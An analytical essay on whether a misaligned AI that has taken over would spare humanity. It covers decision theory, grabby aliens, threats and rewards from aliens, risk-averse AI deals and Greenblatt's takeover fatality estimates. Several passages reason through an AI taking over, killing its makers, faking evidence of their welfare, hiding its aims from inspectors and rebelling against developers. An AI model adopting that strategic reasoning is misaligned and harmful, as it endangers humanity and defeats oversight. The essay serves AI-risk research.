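A misaligned AI might spare its makers even if no distant civilisation had set anything aside to reward it. One proponent calls this policy "preserving progenitors". The AI doesn't know whether alien superintelligences exist, where they are, or what they would think of an AI that had destroyed the species that built it. It can kill its makers later but may not be able to bring them back, so waiting preserves both options. This reasoning applies even if no aliens exist, as long as the AI can't rule them out.

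The proponent expects the policy to appeal to different reasoners for different reasons.

- A **causal** reasoner spares its makers only if it expects to get something by doing so, such as peace with aliens it meets later. Once they have no further use, it stops protecting them.
- An **evidential** reasoner spares them if doing so would be good news about its own future. But destroying them could be good news too, if ruthless AIs are the ones that tend to survive.
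- A **functional or updateless** reasoner may treat its choice as settling how similar AIs elsewhere treat their own makers. It spares them if it would do better in a universe of restrained and trustworthy AIs.

The proponent thinks the case is strongest for functional and updateless reasoners and weakest for causal ones, but that ranking looks doubtful for a paperclip maximiser. In the rule *rb* > *c*, *b* is what our AI gains when an alien AI shows mercy. A friendly AI gains because its makers care about their own kind elsewhere. A maximiser gets no paperclips when an alien AI spares its makers, so its *b* is zero, and even a perfect correlation gives it no reason to hold back.

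Correlation could still matter if the AI chose a broader policy, such as giving some weight to the values of every AI that reasons as it does. Under this policy, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the other participants would make some paperclips in return, and the AI would protect humans only as far as those participants cared about them. Otherwise, the case for restraint depends on reputation, an ordinary causal motive that requires the AI to expect to meet somebody.

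### How soon would the AI meet anyone?

The proponent relies on the "grabby aliens" model from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). In this model, civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control and last until another such civilisation displaces them.

The model is meant to explain why humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. If life has to get through *n* very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it does so within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should then appear far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues suppose that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so that a species like ours can only appear before they do.

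"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, and the date humans appeared to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise. We see no alien territory in the sky, which suggests that these civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, because we would probably have noticed slower ones. On these estimates, they already control 40–50% of the universe, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

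An AI that plans for the whole future of the universe might care about a meeting that far off. But if it discounted the future by only one part in a million per year, something 200 million years away would have practically no weight.

The model also assumes that expansion is easy to see, which *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions. Astronomers have searched infrared data for galaxies where a civilisation has turned most of the starlight into waste heat, and they found no obvious cases. This is evidence against conspicuous civilisations, but machines could spread without changing a galaxy's appearance that much, so an AI that saw no other civilisations couldn't conclude that none were nearby.

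### What would the aliens want to know?

Reputation can protect humans only if the aliens would treat the AI better for having spared humans. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These beings may have norms, and a new superintelligence would be better than humans at working out what those norms are and why following them would be prudent.

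But such norms might not help an AI's makers at all. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of misaligned AIs that happen to share one goal. They might prefer our alignment project to fail, because it would then produce another AI like them. He also thinks the host plausibly cares more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its particular goals. An AI could keep every agreement with its equals and still treat its makers as raw material. The proponent of preserving progenitors admits this and compares humans to honey bees, which have rarely mattered in negotiations between people.

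Aliens who did care would need to check how the AI had treated its makers. The AI could force people to pretend to be happy when aliens visit, or kill them and fabricate the evidence. If faking is easier than keeping people alive, aliens will expect fakes and ignore the evidence, so the AI gains nothing by keeping anyone alive. The proponent has no strong answer to this. Sparing people may also prove little, because it takes so few resources that a ruthless AI could easily do it for its reputation.

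The AIs may have better evidence than the survival of their makers. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that the AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. The proponent replies that an AI would be unwise to reveal its mind to a stranger that might be more advanced, and that the stranger could hide its own aims. Either AI could offer its makers' survival as evidence without revealing its mind.

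This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that aliens would predict how the AI would treat them from how it treated humans. Soares imagines a paperclip maximiser whose mind has parts that humans can't understand but an alien superintelligence can. The aliens see that it keeps its word to anyone who can read its mind properly, so they trade with it. It loses no trading partners by betraying the humans, who couldn't.

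### Broadcasting a threat or a warning

If aliens might not otherwise care how an AI treats its makers, humans could ask them to. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humanity send other civilisations everything it knows about alignment, together with a commitment about what our friendly AI will do if we succeed in building one:

- It will fight any AI whose goals are not those of its makers.
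- It will also fight a friendly AI whose makers knew of the commitment but did not make the same one.
- It will share the universe with a friendly AI whose makers did.

Fighting could mean war, or filling space with whatever the other AI most dislikes. If alien civilisations make the same commitment and our own project fails, our misaligned AI will expect to meet enemies. This is meant to make it change its own goals to give humans something rather than risk destruction. Civilisations that don't join would benefit from this protection without helping to provide it, so the proposal includes punishing them too.

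A rough calculation shows how much the AI might give up. If both AIs expand at the same speed, each controls resources in proportion to the cube of its age. Suppose the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources. An AI that meets an opponent half its age then has an 8-to-1 advantage in resources and about an 11% chance of losing. If it values all resources equally, it would give up to 11% of what it has to avoid war. For an opponent a tenth of its age, the figure is about 0.1%, which is still far more than humans need to survive.

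One commenter raised several objections. Aliens who receive the message may not know how to build such a commitment into their AI. Commitments are also hard to verify, because a computer might switch programs when an alien scanner comes near. Any listener is more likely to be an AI than a civilisation still deciding how to build one. If a paperclip maximiser is already expanding towards us, we would be announcing, while still small and weak, that we will never compromise with it.

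The proposal's author hadn't thought of some of these problems and accepted that they were serious. Sending the message is also a problem, since our radio signals become illegible after a few hundred light years. The author fell back on arguing that if humanity made the commitment without sending the message, that would be at least some evidence that other civilisations might do the same. But the scheme then depends on a correlation between civilisations, and the author gives little reason to think it is strong.

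A gentler proposal is to warn aliens not to run any program or build any machine that they receive from Earth. A misaligned AI might spread fastest by transmitting instructions that trick other civilisations into building copies of it. The warning would make this harder, and so make a takeover slightly less rewarding. It would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well. One suggested target is the Andromeda galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light years away, so a reply would take some five million years to arrive. Until then, the AI could not take silence from there as a sign that nobody had heard.

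Critics replied that the signal would need an enormous amount of energy, and that any aliens able to receive it probably know about us already. A defender compared the warning to shouting through an open window that an attacker is in the room, when neither you nor the attacker knows whether police are outside. This comparison makes the plan look better than it is. An attacker in a city knows that police exist and might well be near, whereas a superintelligence could estimate how likely it was that anyone could pick up such a faint signal. It would also know that aliens might exist whether or not humans had sent one.

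### Would a misaligned AI give in to threats?

A causal reasoner gives in to a threat if it believes that the threat is real and that the punishment would be worse than giving in. Soares thinks that an agent following logical decision theory would refuse. He defines a threat as a commitment to make both yourself and another agent worse off in order to change what the other agent does. An agent known to give in encourages others to threaten it, but anyone who can predict that an agent will refuse has no reason to threaten it, because carrying out the punishment would harm them and gain them nothing.

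Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI loses 1 unit of utility if it gives in and 10 if it is punished. Let *e* be the share of potential threateners who would punish it even if they knew in advance that it would refuse. For each potential threatener, the AI loses 1 unit if its policy is to give in, and 10*e* units on average if its policy is to refuse. It does better to refuse if *e* is less than one in ten.

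The share of stubborn threateners also depends on the AI's policy. If it gave in to agents who couldn't be talked out of punishing it, others would have a reason to remove their ability to reconsider and hide that they had done so. Soares therefore expects it to refuse stubborn threateners too, though he allows that the answer would differ if it could never meet anyone who would do this.

Soares expects misaligned AIs to ignore threats meant to change their behaviour, and the commitment to fight them is such a threat. To influence these AIs, people who propose the punishment because it might work would have to carry it out even when they could see that it had achieved nothing. But if they would punish an AI whatever it did, it would have no reason to change its behaviour.

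However, threats are hard to define, and one commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI is implicitly threatening us as well. Aliens who attack a paperclip maximiser because they fear it or want its stars are not making a threat, so the AI would have to take them into account like any other danger. It might offer them territory in return for peace, but sparing its makers would help only if that made the aliens less hostile.

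Rewards avoid this problem. Aliens who would otherwise have nothing to do with the AI can offer to trade with it on condition that its makers are still alive. The AI has no reason to refuse such an offer on principle, so its decision depends on whether the offer is large enough.

### What friendly aliens would have to pay

In 2022, Soares criticised the hope that a paperclip maximiser would leave humanity a few galaxies because of its decision theory. The maximiser would share only if doing so got it more paperclips. Friendly aliens who want it to give half its region to humans must therefore provide more paperclips than it could have made in that half. Its machinery is already in place, so making paperclips takes fewer resources in its own region than anywhere else.

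For example, if transaction costs are 10%, the aliens must turn 1.1 galaxies of their own into paperclips to get one galaxy for humans. They could have filled those 1.1 galaxies with happy people instead. The trade makes sense only if they put a special value on saving people who already exist, as with any compassionate rescue.

Soares suspected that dividing people between regions would be a loss in itself, because two people have more fun together in one room than in separate rooms. A commenter replied that the benefits of extra company disappear long before a population reaches a trillion, so two separate societies of a trillion people are practically as good as one of two trillion. The same commenter would choose a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including friends and family, over a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. A civilisation with preferences like these might give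 up the resources needed to save a small group of survivors, but not those needed to secure half a universe.

The humans who build the AI can't easily offer it anything themselves. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe, and they switch it on because an expected quarter seems better than what they would get from the next project. An AI that intends to betray them gets switched on too, and it ends up with twice as many paperclips as one that keeps its word. The humans are like the rock marked "cooperate", because their choice doesn't depend on what the AI actually intends. For it to depend on that, they would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to tell whether this particular AI would keep its word, and Soares thinks that people who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

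### If the AI is easily satisfied

So far, the AI has valued every extra star as much as the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs so that additional resources are worth less and less to them. The research organisation has deals between AIs and humans in mind, not aliens. Its standard example is an AI that values *w* dollars' worth of resources at

$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}.$$

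By this formula, $394 is worth about 0.98 and the whole universe is worth almost exactly 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it for cooperating. An offer of about $394 is then enough to keep it from rebelling. The first row below shows this case, and the other two use different odds. The last column is for an AI that values all resources equally.

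| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Payment that satisfies the risk-averse AI | Share of the universe that satisfies the other AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 99% | 90% | No amount | No amount |

As the last row shows, small payments don't restrain an AI that thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to make deals with weaker AIs first, so that those AIs could help align the more powerful ones.

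But once an AI of this kind has won, it has almost everything it could want. It hardly cares about gaining another galaxy from friendly aliens or losing a planet to humans, and mainly cares about the chance of losing everything. Suppose that sparing humans lowers the chance of a disastrous war with aliens by one in 100,000, but adds a one-in-10,000 chance that humans build a successful rival. The AI would then do better to kill them, unless it could make them harmless in some other way. If the two figures were reversed, it would protect them, however many resources this took.

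Distant offers also have little influence on such an AI before it takes over, because it prefers reliable offers to large ones. In Forethought's example, an AI that is 51% sure its developers will pay it $394 turns down an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thinks the outsider is at most 50% likely to pay. Friendly aliens who promise paperclips in a region the AI will never see are in the same position as that outsider, and they can't make up for its doubts by promising more.

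Forethought points out that, under its formula for risk aversion, an AI that rejects each of a set of independent gambles also rejects the whole set. Correlation with its copies therefore gives such an AI no reason to give up its caution. With many other kinds of risk aversion, copies that each face a separate gamble might prefer that they all gamble, because their wins and losses tend to average out. They might reach this agreement without communicating.

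Soares accepts that an easily satisfied AI might be more generous. If it mainly wants to protect its own reward signal, it may value its last star so little that it would give that star up for the remote chance that humans are worth trading with. He still guesses that humans would get nothing.

### The tiny share that would keep people alive

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that decision theory won't persuade a misaligned AI to hand over a large part of the universe. He thinks this matters little to people who want to know whether they will survive, because it would be enough for them if the AI spent somewhere between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what existing humans want.

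He gives more detailed estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it will eventually control. Running only digital copies of their minds might use a trillionth. These figures greatly weaken Soares's argument about how much friendly aliens would have to give up, because they could give up a billionth of a region even if they got less for it than they could have had at home.

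However, an AI that cares slightly about humans won't always spend a small share of its resources on them. If it values each kilogram of living human at a millionth of what it values a kilogram of paperclips, it would turn everyone into paperclips. If it instead values humanity's survival at a millionth of the value of the whole universe, it would readily give up a billionth of the universe to keep humanity alive. Greenblatt thinks the second kind of concern is quite natural. Even most people who want to maximise total welfare wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

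He puts the chance that a misaligned AI has at least a small motive at about 85%, whether from its own preferences, from trade with aliens it meets, or from ECL and acausal trade. He also sees about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing one another to expand. Or the AI might never act on the motive, as large organisations rarely do much about their smallest priorities.

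A small motive to spare people also does little to protect those whose deaths would help the AI seize or keep power. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Greenblatt attributes about 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion.

One reader shared many of his intuitions but put the chance that the AI has even a small motive at no more than 10–15%. Most of that came from trade with aliens (5–10%), and about 1% came from trade with humans in more successful branches. The reader mainly doubted whether kind aliens would regret the loss of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for, as the trade would require. Greenblatt thinks very few civilisations need to feel this way, because even a tiny fraction of them could compensate the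 AI for so small a loss. But the AI would also have to care about being compensated, which he admits isn't obvious.
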